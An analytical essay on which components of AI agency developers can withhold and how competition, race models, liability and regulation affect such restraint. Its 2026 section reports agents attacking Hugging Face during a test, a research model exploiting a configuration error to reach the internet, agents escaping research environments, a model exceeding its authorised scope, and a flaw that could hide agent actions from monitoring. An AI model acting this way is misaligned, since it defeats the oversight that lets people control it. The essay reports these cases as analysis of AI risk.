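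Adding the separate losses also overstates what a developer would lose by withholding both components. Starting from the full system, a developer loses 17 by removing autonomy, 18 by removing the long horizon, and only 20 by removing both. A developer that has already given up one of them therefore loses only 2 or 3 more by giving up the other.

These results depend on how cumbersome the approval process is. If the manager can approve the finished close as a single draft, the long-horizon assistant might be worth 26 with approval instead of 13. Autonomy would then add only 4, and the extra value from the combination would fall from 15 to 2.

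Components can also replace each other. The experiments with notes files suggested that a coding agent gains little from notes about a project it can investigate for itself. Suppose that either notes or the ability to carry out a long investigation would raise an agent's value from 10 to 18, and that having both would raise it to 20. A developer that tested removing each component separately would see the value fall by only 2 each time and conclude that neither mattered much, even though removing both would lower it by 10.

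### Which components need which

Long tasks often need autonomy because they outlast the working day. An assistant that starts closing the books at six in the evening and needs approval at nine may have to wait eleven hours for the manager to arrive. Autonomy is less useful to an assistant that can process only one invoice at a time and needs somebody to start each job.

Long tasks also need stored notes. Suppose each action adds 1,000 tokens to the context, and the model can process 200,000. After 200 actions the context is full, and the scaffold has to summarise the older material or move it into files. An agent without good notes may then repeat a failed attempt or lose track of an instruction. A task that takes thousands of actions can therefore require memory even if the customer never gives the agent another task.

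Generality matters for long projects because they often mix several kinds of work. Opening a second yard might take the building firm 20 hours of budgeting, permit applications, contracts and hiring. If a narrow system can do 17 of those hours, and the other three are spread evenly through the project, a person has to step in three times. The longest stretch the system can work alone is then a little over four hours, almost 80% less than the full 20, even though it can do 85% of the work.

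Memory adapts a general model to a particular firm, and a system that does many kinds of work can use each stored fact in more places. For example, the end date of a lease matters for a cash forecast as well as for the lease itself. But a stored fact also has more chances to distort an unrelated answer.

Memory has a mixed effect on autonomy. Without it, the assistant makes the same mistake with every crane invoice, so the manager has to keep checking them. Once the assistant remembers her correction, she can stop checking those invoices. But if she stops checking its work altogether, a mistaken rule in its notes can go uncorrected for months.

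Generality can reduce the value of autonomy. An assistant that might also negotiate a lease or dismiss a subcontractor is harder to test than a narrow system, so the firm has reason to keep requiring approval for its actions for longer.

### What customers can put back

Leaving a component out has little effect if the developer's customers can easily add it. A customer can turn a model that only produces text into a simple agent by writing a program that runs in a loop. The program sends the model a goal and a list of available commands, runs the command the model chooses, and includes the result in the next request. This repeats until the model replies that the task is finished. If the program runs each command without human approval, the customer has added autonomy, and if it saves notes to a file, she has added memory.

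*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains how a scaffold can turn even a model trained only to predict text into an agent. If each request states a goal, the model produces what a person with that goal would probably have written. The scaffold supplies the goal again at every step, so the model doesn't need one of its own.

Within weeks of OpenAI opening an interface to its GPT-3 model in June 2020, someone had connected the model to a computer's command line and tried to make it work by itself. In 2023, the open-source program AutoGPT ran GPT-4 in a loop and gave it web search and a place to save files. AutoGPT attracted a lot of attention, but it often repeated itself or got stuck. OpenClaw, a free personal agent that spread quickly in early 2026, runs on the user's own computer and calls whichever company's model the user chooses. It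 takes instructions through messaging apps, keeps its notes in text files, and starts up at regular intervals to check whether there is anything to do.

The basic loop changed much less over these years than the models, whose 50% horizons grew from seconds to hours by METR's estimates. Developers had also begun to train their models to use tools inside such loops. Most of the competence that made users' scaffolds useful came from the developers.

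Small differences in competence have large effects on tasks with many steps. Anthony Aguirre (2025) calculates in *Keep the Future Human* that a task with 20 steps, all of which must go right, succeeds about half the time if each step is 97% reliable. With 50 steps, a model that gets each one right 90% of the time succeeds in about one attempt in 200. At 99% per step it succeeds 61% of the time, and at 99.9% about 95%. A scaffold can raise these rates by checking the work and retrying failed steps, but it can't help a model that keeps making the same mistake or doesn't recognise its mistakes.

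| Component withheld | What a customer can add | What usually stays missing |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Software that carries out the model's suggestions | Good judgement about when to stop |
| Horizon | A loop that keeps the model working | The reliability that long tasks need |
| Generality | Documents, tools and other models | Skills that none of the models has |
| Memory | Notes and searches of past work | Skills that are hard to put into words |

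Aguirre reached a similar view about agency in general. In a list of abilities in which AI still fell short of human experts, he noted that developers could turn language models into agents with *wrappers*, another word for scaffolds. He gave a 90% chance that known techniques of this kind would bring agency to human level, 5% that larger models alone would, and 5% that it would take new methods. These are one person's estimates, but the agents of 2026 fit them well.

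How easily customers can add a component themselves affects both its commercial value and how well withholding it works as a safeguard. If a developer left out built-in memory, the manager would only have to spend a few minutes a day maintaining a file, but the omission would prevent very little because she would still have an assistant with memory. Withholding competence is a much greater loss to customers and harder for them to undo. Defaults still have some effect because many people won't install a scaffold, but they are least likely to deter the people most determined to have an agent.

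### When several tools make an agent

A company could also build an agent by combining programs that are not agents by themselves. In Carlsmith's example, four programs share the work of a chief executive's planning, including generating plans, forecasting their earnings and dividing an accepted plan into tasks.

The whole can still be an agent. Carlsmith allows for a planning agent made entirely of parts that aren't agents, and he notes that the company designed this combination to plan. His standard is whether we can predict a system's behaviour by treating it as if it chose actions for their expected results. If the price of steel doubled, we would expect the combined system to drop a plan to build a warehouse and propose renting one, because renting would then have the better forecast. We can predict this from the company's objective and the forecasts, without examining the individual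 programs.

A different definition leads to the same conclusion. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) say an agent must generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. A thermostat does not meet this definition because it always applies the same rule. In the chief executive example, one program supplies the possible actions and another supplies the link to outcomes. The combination adapts when the company updates its forecasts.

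Miehling and colleagues at IBM Research argue that developers underestimate both the abilities and the risks of AI by focusing on individual models. They expect interactions between simple agents, people and their surroundings to produce abilities that no single part has. They are proposing a field of research, and they don't estimate how often such abilities will appear unexpectedly. But the chief executive example doesn't depend on unexpected abilities, because it only requires a company to connect its programs on purpose.

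If a manager reads the list of tasks and decides what to do, the combination is a planning tool. It becomes an agent in Karnofsky's sense, without any change to the four programs, if the list goes straight to software that carries out the tasks. Even if each program is narrow, finishes in seconds and retains nothing, the combination could deal with the whole business, work on a plan for months and keep its history in the company's database. A company could connect Drexler's bounded services in the same way.

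A rule applied to each product separately would therefore miss some agents. Dividing the work still lets the company read each plan as it passes from one program to the next, and stop it there. The company loses this advantage if the programs exchange plans in a form that people can't read, or exchange so many that nobody reads them.

### Aguirre's proposal

Aguirre argues that the worst risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, great generality and high intelligence. He wants to prevent that combination and leave developers free to build almost everything else. He uses "intelligence" to mean competence at cognitive tasks. Intelligence in this sense overlaps with horizon, since only a competent system can complete long and difficult tasks, and he treats memory as one of the abilities that intelligence requires.

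Only humans now have all three properties to a high degree, so a system that matched them could replace people altogether. Aguirre also expects that such a system would be impossible to control once it became far more capable than we are. Systems that lack one of the properties are much easier to manage. For example, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, a very capable general system can be passive and only answer questions, and a personal assistant can be general and autonomous with limited abilities.

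He thinks we "may lose surprisingly little" by stopping there, because scientists and doctors could get most of the benefits from powerful tools. His evidence includes AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which used about one hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. But AlphaFold is a favourable example because it could learn from a large public database of known protein structures, while many other jobs have few examples to learn from. The loss could also be substantial if the components strengthen one another as much as in the invented table, where the full combination is worth more than twice as much as any partial one.

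Aguirre's main short-term measure would make the combination expensive by subjecting developers of systems with all three properties to *strict liability*, which means paying for harm even if nobody could prove they were careless. In some cases, executives would also face criminal charges. Developers could avoid these rules by showing that their system was weak, narrow or passive, or that they had adequate guarantees of safety and control. They would then face ordinary liability, which depends on fault.

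In the invented table, a long-horizon model is worth 30 without approval and 13 with it, so a developer that can charge the customer for the full value gains 17 by removing approval. Expected liability of more than 17 would make the version with approval more profitable. The liability doesn't have to exceed 30, because the developer can still sell the version with approval.

One objection is that customers would buy a passive system and add the autonomy themselves. Aguirre concedes much of this in a note, saying that pushing hard on any one of the three properties tends to raise the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous. He suggests training models with little ability to plan ahead, or building question-answering systems that avoid questions about what to do.

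Stopping a system from giving advice or from planning would reduce its value as well as its risk. A building firm that asks whether to buy or hire a crane needs an answer, and a model that couldn't plan would be worse at drawing up a schedule, even if a person approved every line. Training methods such as MONA may reduce its value less, because they restrict what the system has learned to pursue but still let it draw up long plans.

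Aguirre also relies on measures that don't depend on how customers use a model. His strict liability would be joint and several among all parties responsible for a product, so a company that sold a scaffold and the developer of the model inside it could both have to pay. He would also limit the computation that goes into any model, starting at 10²⁷ operations, which was more than anyone had used when he wrote in March 2025. A second limit would restrict how fast a system may run, counting connected models together. Both limits restrict competence, which customers can't add with a scaffold.

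A fixed limit on computation would weaken over time, though. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable models, after five years developers could do with 10²⁷ operations what had taken nearly 100 times as many.

Aguirre's exemption for narrow systems is the most convincing, because customers would struggle to add knowledge that a system never learned. His exemption for passive systems is much weaker. He says regulators should assume that people will remove any removable safeguard from a widely available model. A regulator who followed that advice would have to judge a model by what it can do inside an ordinary scaffold, and many general models that only answer questions would then not qualify for the exemption.

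### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, and his colleagues propose building a very capable general system without goals. They describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances*, the actions a system can take. They argue that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they fear, so removing one should prevent most ways of losing control. Their design removes goal-directedness and, for added safety, restricts affordances to estimating probabilities.

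The *Scientist AI* has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and gives more weight to simple theories that fit the data well. An inference machine then estimates the probability of an answer by averaging over those theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose two theories explain the data equally well. One gives a new drug a 90% chance of causing serious harm, and the other gives it a 2% chance. The Scientist AI would average the two and put the risk at 46%. Bengio and colleagues say that an ordinary neural network may settle on one theory and be far too confident, because its training doesn't reward it for keeping both.

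In their argument, a system that pursues a goal needs a persistent record of it. The Scientist AI therefore starts afresh with each question and always gives the same answer to the same question. This is meant to keep it from developing autonomy that nobody asked for. The building firm could still attach its bookkeeping rules to each question, so it would lose some convenience but keep most of the benefit.

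Even a system that only makes predictions can affect the world. If voters trust a forecast that a candidate will lose an election, her supporters may stay at home. When any of several forecasts could come true because people believed it, the system would in effect be choosing among those outcomes. To avoid this, users could ask the system to predict what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer.

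Bengio and colleagues expect the Scientist AI to be very useful in science. It would suggest the experiments most likely to distinguish between competing theories, people would carry them out, and the results would be added to its data. This partly answers Gwern, who counted the choice of experiments among the advantages of agents, because the Scientist AI can choose experiments without running them. It would be less effective than an agent mainly where experiments are so fast that most of the time is spent waiting for a person.

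Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could restore autonomy, memory and a goal all at once by writing software that repeatedly asks the Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carries out the answer and includes the results in the next question. They also warn that asking for plans could bring back some of the dangers of goal-seeking, since a plan likely to succeed may involve gaining power or exploiting a loophole in the safety rules.

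They reply that a second copy of the Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail. It would estimate the risk that a question or answer could lead to harm, and the system would withhold the answer if that risk was too high. They add that technical measures won't be enough without security, regulation and international treaties. The guardrail protects a system that its developer hosts, but someone who had stolen or downloaded the model could run it without the guardrail, so the security of the weights matters as much as the design.

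The design would still have value if people turned it into an agent, because the agent's goal would come from its user, whereas current training methods may produce goals that nobody intended. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a Scientist AI converted into an agent, with its guardrails in place, would be a good starting point for making safer agents. Taking the goal from the user doesn't help if that goal is harmful, and they present the design mainly as protection against accidents.

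Whether anyone can build it is also uncertain. In early 2025, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on short theories in particular fields, using networks much smaller than those of the leading models. For the near term, Bengio and colleagues propose adapting an existing language model to check what other AI systems are about to do.

Restoration is less of a problem for that use. A company that buys a guardrail wants a reliable estimate of whether its agent's next action will do harm, and it gains nothing by letting the guardrail act on its own. But Bengio and colleagues say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so somebody would have to pay for a second system of the same standard.

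## When a developer can hold a component back despite competitors

Suppose two developers sell bookkeeping assistants at the same price, and only one assistant can pay invoices without approval. The developer that requires approval will lose some customers but keep others, who prefer its reports, already have years of records in its assistant, or never compare the two products. The developer's losses depend on how much better the autonomous assistant is and how readily buyers switch to a better product.

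### How many customers a restrained developer loses

Economists often describe such choices with the *logit* model. With two products at the same price, the share of buyers who choose the restrained one is

1 / (1 + e^d)

Here e is the constant 2.718, and d is the quality gap scaled by how strongly buyers respond to it. If we measure the gap in dollars a month, d is the gap divided by a second sum of money, which expresses how much buyers differ in their other preferences. Autonomy was worth $100 a month to the building firm, so a market of similar firms might look like this:

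| Spread of buyers' other preferences | d | Restrained product's share |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 a month | 0.1 | 47.5% |
| $100 a month | 1 | 27% |
| $33 a month | 3 | 5% |

The autonomous assistant is better by the same $100 in every row. That advantage has little effect on buyers' choices when products are hard to compare or switch away from, so a developer whose assistant has stored a lot about its customers can restrain it more in other respects with less risk of losing them. Buyers respond strongly when the products are nearly interchangeable, as when a software company can switch models by changing a line of code.

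Charging less may not increase the restrained developer's earnings. Suppose d is 1, the market has 1,000 firms, and the developer earns a margin of $150 a month on each customer. It has 269 customers and earns about $40,000 a month. Cutting its monthly price by $50 halves the gap and brings it to 378 customers, but its earnings fall to about $38,000.

A rule that makes both developers require approval sets d to zero, and each gets half the market. Customers still lose the $100 a month, and a few may stop buying, but neither developer loses business to the other. The rule works less well if it leaves a developer out. With three developers and a d of 1, one that holds back alone gets 15.5% of the market. If two hold back, they get 21% each and the third gets 58%. Each of the two does better than it would by holding back alone, but the third has a strong reason not to join them.

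### A race with one winner

A developer with a quarter of the market can survive. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models harsher competition, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI and coming second is worth little.

In their model, each of n teams has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − E, where E is the enmity between teams. At E = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

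The model assumes that each team picks the safety level that is best for it, given what the others do. The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that lowers s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × E to it. But with probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and then it has merely added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

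s × E / µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ / (n × E)

If this is greater than 1, the teams take full precautions. Safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them increases. It rises with µ, because when µ is high, capability decides the race and a team gains little by skipping precautions.

The paper also solves the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ set at 2, its formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

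| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, E = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, E = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, E = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, E = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams raises the risk throughout this table, but it can lower the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At µ = 10 and E = 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

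Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance was always at least as safe as either kind of information. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by E, up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a close rival therefore takes almost no precautions.

Today's developers are close to the public case, since they test one another's models within days of release. Armstrong and colleagues note, however, that secrecy can undermine the trust needed for an agreement that could end the race altogether. Outside inspectors might supply some of that trust with less danger if they reported on a company's precautions but not on its progress toward its next model.

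The model fits the competition to automate AI research better than the market for bookkeeping assistants, which it describes poorly because no single company wins everything there. Even in the research competition, it applies to a component of agency only if leaving that component out slows a developer down. A company that made its research agents wait for approval of every experiment would fall behind. A company that kept an approval step in a product for builders would lose sales, but this would barely delay its next model.

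### The case that agents are unavoidable

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has argued that once human-level agents are possible, they will outcompete people with tools in every important contest, including those for money, power and knowledge. He thinks a future in which tools do the same work better and more cheaply is incoherent, or at least very implausible. He also expects some training methods to produce agents even when nobody intends it. Carlsmith was less certain, and in 2021 estimated about an 80% chance that developers would have strong incentives to build the planning systems he was worried about.

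The companies' behaviour so far supports Kokotajlo's claim about demand. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, notes that the leading developers are building agents because "it makes business sense": users want them and investors are excited about them. By mid-2025, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and xAI had all promoted agents as the next stage of their business.

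Militaries have a similar incentive. Gwern says the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and cites signs that operational pressure was turning human control into a formality. The Pentagon had always promised to keep a person involved in decisions, but by 2019 some of its papers discussed weapons whose actions people would only audit afterwards.

Kokotajlo's argument is about who wins a contest under given rules. The conclusion that agents are unavoidable also requires that nobody changes the rules, but people do change them when they dislike the likely winner. The Tour de France, for example, bans motorbikes because a rider on one would win. The conclusion also depends on what the agent competes against, since another agent that pauses only before irreversible actions is a much stronger competitor than a person with a tool.

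### Valuable technologies that people left unused

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* looks for cases in which someone had a large incentive to use a technology but refrained. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts studied three of them. The estimates of value come from AI Impacts' companion list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
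|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to cool the planet | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed even small experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Bans, costly safety rules and local opposition |
| Deliberate infection of volunteers to test Covid-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Medical ethics, enforced by review boards |

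These sums are rough orders of magnitude, but they are large enough to show that a profitable technology can stay unused for decades. In the United States, safety oversight made nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build. The rules also slowed learning, since companies that build few plants don't find out how to build them cheaply. The rules lasted partly because the public blames regulators who approve something that goes wrong but hardly notices when they turn down something useful.

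AI Impacts says its biggest reason for doubt is that the people who could have acted might not have captured the value. Cooling the planet through geoengineering would benefit everyone, whoever paid for it. Nuclear power saves lives by making the air cleaner, but the plant's owner isn't paid for that. An earlier vaccine would have helped the world enormously, yet it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have sold more doses. AI Impacts expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, and the 2026 sales figures support this.

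A second difference is that the same ethical rules bound both Pfizer and Moderna, so Pfizer gave up nothing to Moderna by declining to infect volunteers. In the market-share model, d was zero. The medical case is therefore good evidence that a shared rule can hold against a strong incentive, but it provides little evidence about a firm that holds back alone. Italy's ban on nuclear power is closer to restraint by one party, since neighbouring France kept its reactors. But Italy could import electricity and carry on with its other industries, whereas a developer that loses its customers may go out of business.

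AI Impacts has other doubts about applying these lessons to AI. The taboo on geoengineering research restrained a small field at an early stage, whereas AI already employs many people. The taboo also weakened quickly once the editor of a leading climate journal broke it. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant while it is under construction, but a data centre that trains an AI may look much like one that updates a search engine. If a single powerful system could cause a global disaster, slowing AI as much as nuclear power was slowed would not be enough.

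### What developers held back in 2026

In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires for more capable models. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what the race model predicts for a leader whose rivals can see its progress.

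*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies, says that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing automated AI development everywhere at once.

The same month, during a test of their hacking skills, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites that attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's highest level of cyber risk. OpenAI paused frontier training work and moved resources to safety, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). According to Axios, the pause covered two weeks of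 the reinforcement learning that prepares new models for release.

A second pause followed on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to Press Trust of India, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed on 1 October. During the break, teams of agents tried to escape the company's research environments, and some succeeded through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed those flaws and barred the models from the internet during training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

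Late in September, OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the scope people had authorised, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. Such unreliability makes a model riskier as an agent and less attractive as a product. OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up only the improvement between the two versions.

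*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that halting AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable" but that developers must slow down. Anthropic's main step, on 30 November, was to delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable.

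| Measure in 2026 | What it restricted | Component of agency |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge (February) | Nothing; it removed a limit | None |
| OpenAI's first training pause (August) | Further training of new models | None in particular |
| OpenAI's second pause (September) | Training and tool use inside the company | Autonomy, for 11 days |
| OpenAI bars internet access in training (October) | What models can reach while they learn | Autonomy, inside the company |
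| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Release of one model | All of them together |
| Anthropic delays pretraining (November) | Arrival of the next model | None in particular |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait (November) | One use of a new model | Generality, in one field |

Hardly any of these measures withheld a component from customers. Most delayed whole models, and the few that restricted what models could do applied inside the company. OpenAI's pause of its long-horizon model was also internal, and only its limits on Astra's cyber functions applied to the product. Meanwhile, products kept gaining autonomy. For example, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code four days before OpenAI announced its August pause.

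The two companies also kept selling new models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and two more models in November, ten days before its shares began trading. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original pretraining date, so outsiders can't confirm the delay. The blogger still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had already told investors in its stock-market filing about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

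In 2026, two of the most competitive companies in the world slowed parts of their work though no law required it, which is some evidence against the strongest claim about competition. But they mostly held back things that customers did not yet have, and only for weeks.

### How long one firm can hold out

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He adds, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He has an interest in making the delay look like a large sacrifice, but his estimate of the gap between US companies is consistent with how often the lead changed hands in 2026.

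For about three months, a developer with a three-month lead can withhold something its rivals can't yet supply without losing customers over it. After that it loses them gradually. Suppose d is 1, two developers start with half the market each, and 10% of customers reconsider their choice each month. The restrained developer's share falls from 50% to about 46.5% after six weeks and about 33% after a year, and it continues falling toward 27%. If the developer ends the pause after six weeks, it can win back most of the customers it lost, at the same slow pace.

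Delaying training also delays gains in capability. If horizons double every 89 days, as METR estimated in January, a developer that falls six weeks behind sells a model whose horizon is 28% shorter than it would have been. Anthropic's loss is probably smaller because, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), its smaller-scale research continues in the meantime and will make up for some of the delay.

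Many of the best Chinese models have open weights, so a user can run one without any approval step. If these models trail the American leaders by the estimated 6 to 12 months, restraint by every American company would delay a determined user's access to a given level of ability by about that long. That delay may be very useful when the skill helps attackers, because defenders can repair their software first, but the restraint would not work as a permanent limit.

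These periods apply to capabilities that take months to build, but a rival with a model of similar quality can remove its approval step in an afternoon. A developer that keeps its own therefore can't rely on a technical lead, and needs customers who don't mind the step or who want it.

Amodei argues that restraint can also give a developer advantages that lead others to copy it. He says many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies, he says, then become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because AI developers compete fiercely for a few thousand researchers. In the market-share model, better staff would be worth a somewhat higher d.

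In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that the bargain is a good one. Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, which pushes its rivals to go faster. Amodei himself accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Job candidates may also name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. The mechanism also requires practices that outsiders can see. Anthropic has begun to admit embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, and they could make a training delay visible in a way that an announcement can't.

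### Agreements and laws that bind rivals

The four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of Amodei publishing his first essay on 12 September (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The model of market shares would lead us to expect this. A company that would lose heavily by holding back alone may lose little if everyone holds back, so it can favour a common limit and refuse to go first without hypocrisy.

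Agreement in principle has not yet produced a binding limit. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a White House accord of voluntary commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that there were still no new laws or real enforcement at the start of December, eleven weeks after Amodei's essay.

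Competition law is one obstacle, because a court might treat an agreement between rivals to slow down together as a cartel. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need the government's support. A statute avoids the problem because the companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal.

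In his second essay, Amodei proposes such a statute. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that it would let regulators block the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to advance the next generation, except for safety work. The essay gives no figures for the capabilities that would trigger these rules. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improved. They did not say what part the government should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rule.

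These proposals limit how capable a model may be and how quickly it may help build its successor, but none of them specifically limits autonomy, horizon, generality or memory. A developer could comply and still sell an agent that acts without approval, works for days and remembers everything, if its model was below the capability threshold.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", arguing that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments and small ones can't. He has a point about audits. A $5 million audit would take 0.01% of revenue from a company with $50 billion in sales, but a quarter from a firm with $20 million. Amodei's answer is to apply the law only to companies at or near the frontier. That protects small firms, but it also puts them in the position of the outsider in the three-developer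 example. How much business they gain depends on how far behind the frontier they are. If their models are a year behind, few customers will switch to them to avoid a 90-day delay.

### Liability, insurance and the duty of human oversight

Some pressures work against agency even without a new AI law. The most immediate is that many buyers, like the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed, don't want a component until it is reliable. For these buyers d is negative, and at d = −0.5 the product with the approval step would get 62% of the market. This pressure weakens as models improve, so a developer can't count on it for long.

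Liability can hold a component back for longer, because it concerns harm to people who never chose the product. In the earlier bookkeeping example, the building firm and the developer together gained $75 a month from autonomy. Suppose the autonomous version also has a one-in-10,000 chance each month of a failure that costs other people $1 million, an expected harm of $100 a month. If nobody has to pay for that harm, the developer will sell the autonomous version. If the developer must pay, no price will leave both it and the customer better off, so it will keep the approval step.

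Where victims must prove that a company was careless, many will fail, because it is hard to establish why a neural network did something. If only one in four succeeds in the example above, the developer's expected payments fall to $25 a month and autonomy is profitable again. Aguirre's strict liability would solve this problem because victims would not have to prove carelessness. Amodei's proposal does less, but according to Diario TI he says that companies that follow the new safety rules should still be open to lawsuits for damage.

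Insurance turns an uncertain liability into a monthly bill. An insurer that covers 1,000 such firms against this failure would expect about 1.2 claims a year and would need at least $100 a month from each firm. It could offer a discount to firms that keep a human check on large payments, which would show managers how much more they pay to let the agent act without one. But this works only if failures are independent. If all 1,000 firms use the same model and an update makes it fail at all of them on the same day, the claims come to $1 billion. Gwern lists such correlated failures among the worries that may slow agents down. An insurer that can't rule them out has to limit its cover, and cautious firms may then decide not to use the agent for tasks that could lead to a large claim.

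Security incidents make all these risks easier to believe. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. In AI Impacts' case studies, opponents of nuclear power were still citing accidents decades later, and a serious AI accident might have a similar influence. The response could also be misdirected. After the Chernobyl disaster, much of the public concluded that nuclear power should end, although it was a better argument for safer reactors.

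European law goes furthest towards protecting a particular human role. The EU's AI Act requires developers to design *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

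The duties apply to everyone who sells such a system in the EU, so a developer that complies doesn't lose customers there to one that ignores them. But the Act does not generally require a person to approve each action. It may be enough that a recruiter can follow what the system is doing and reverse its decisions, even though a busy recruiter may rarely do either. Most coding agents and the building firm's bookkeeping assistant are not high-risk systems under the Act, so these duties barely affect the largest current market for autonomous AI.
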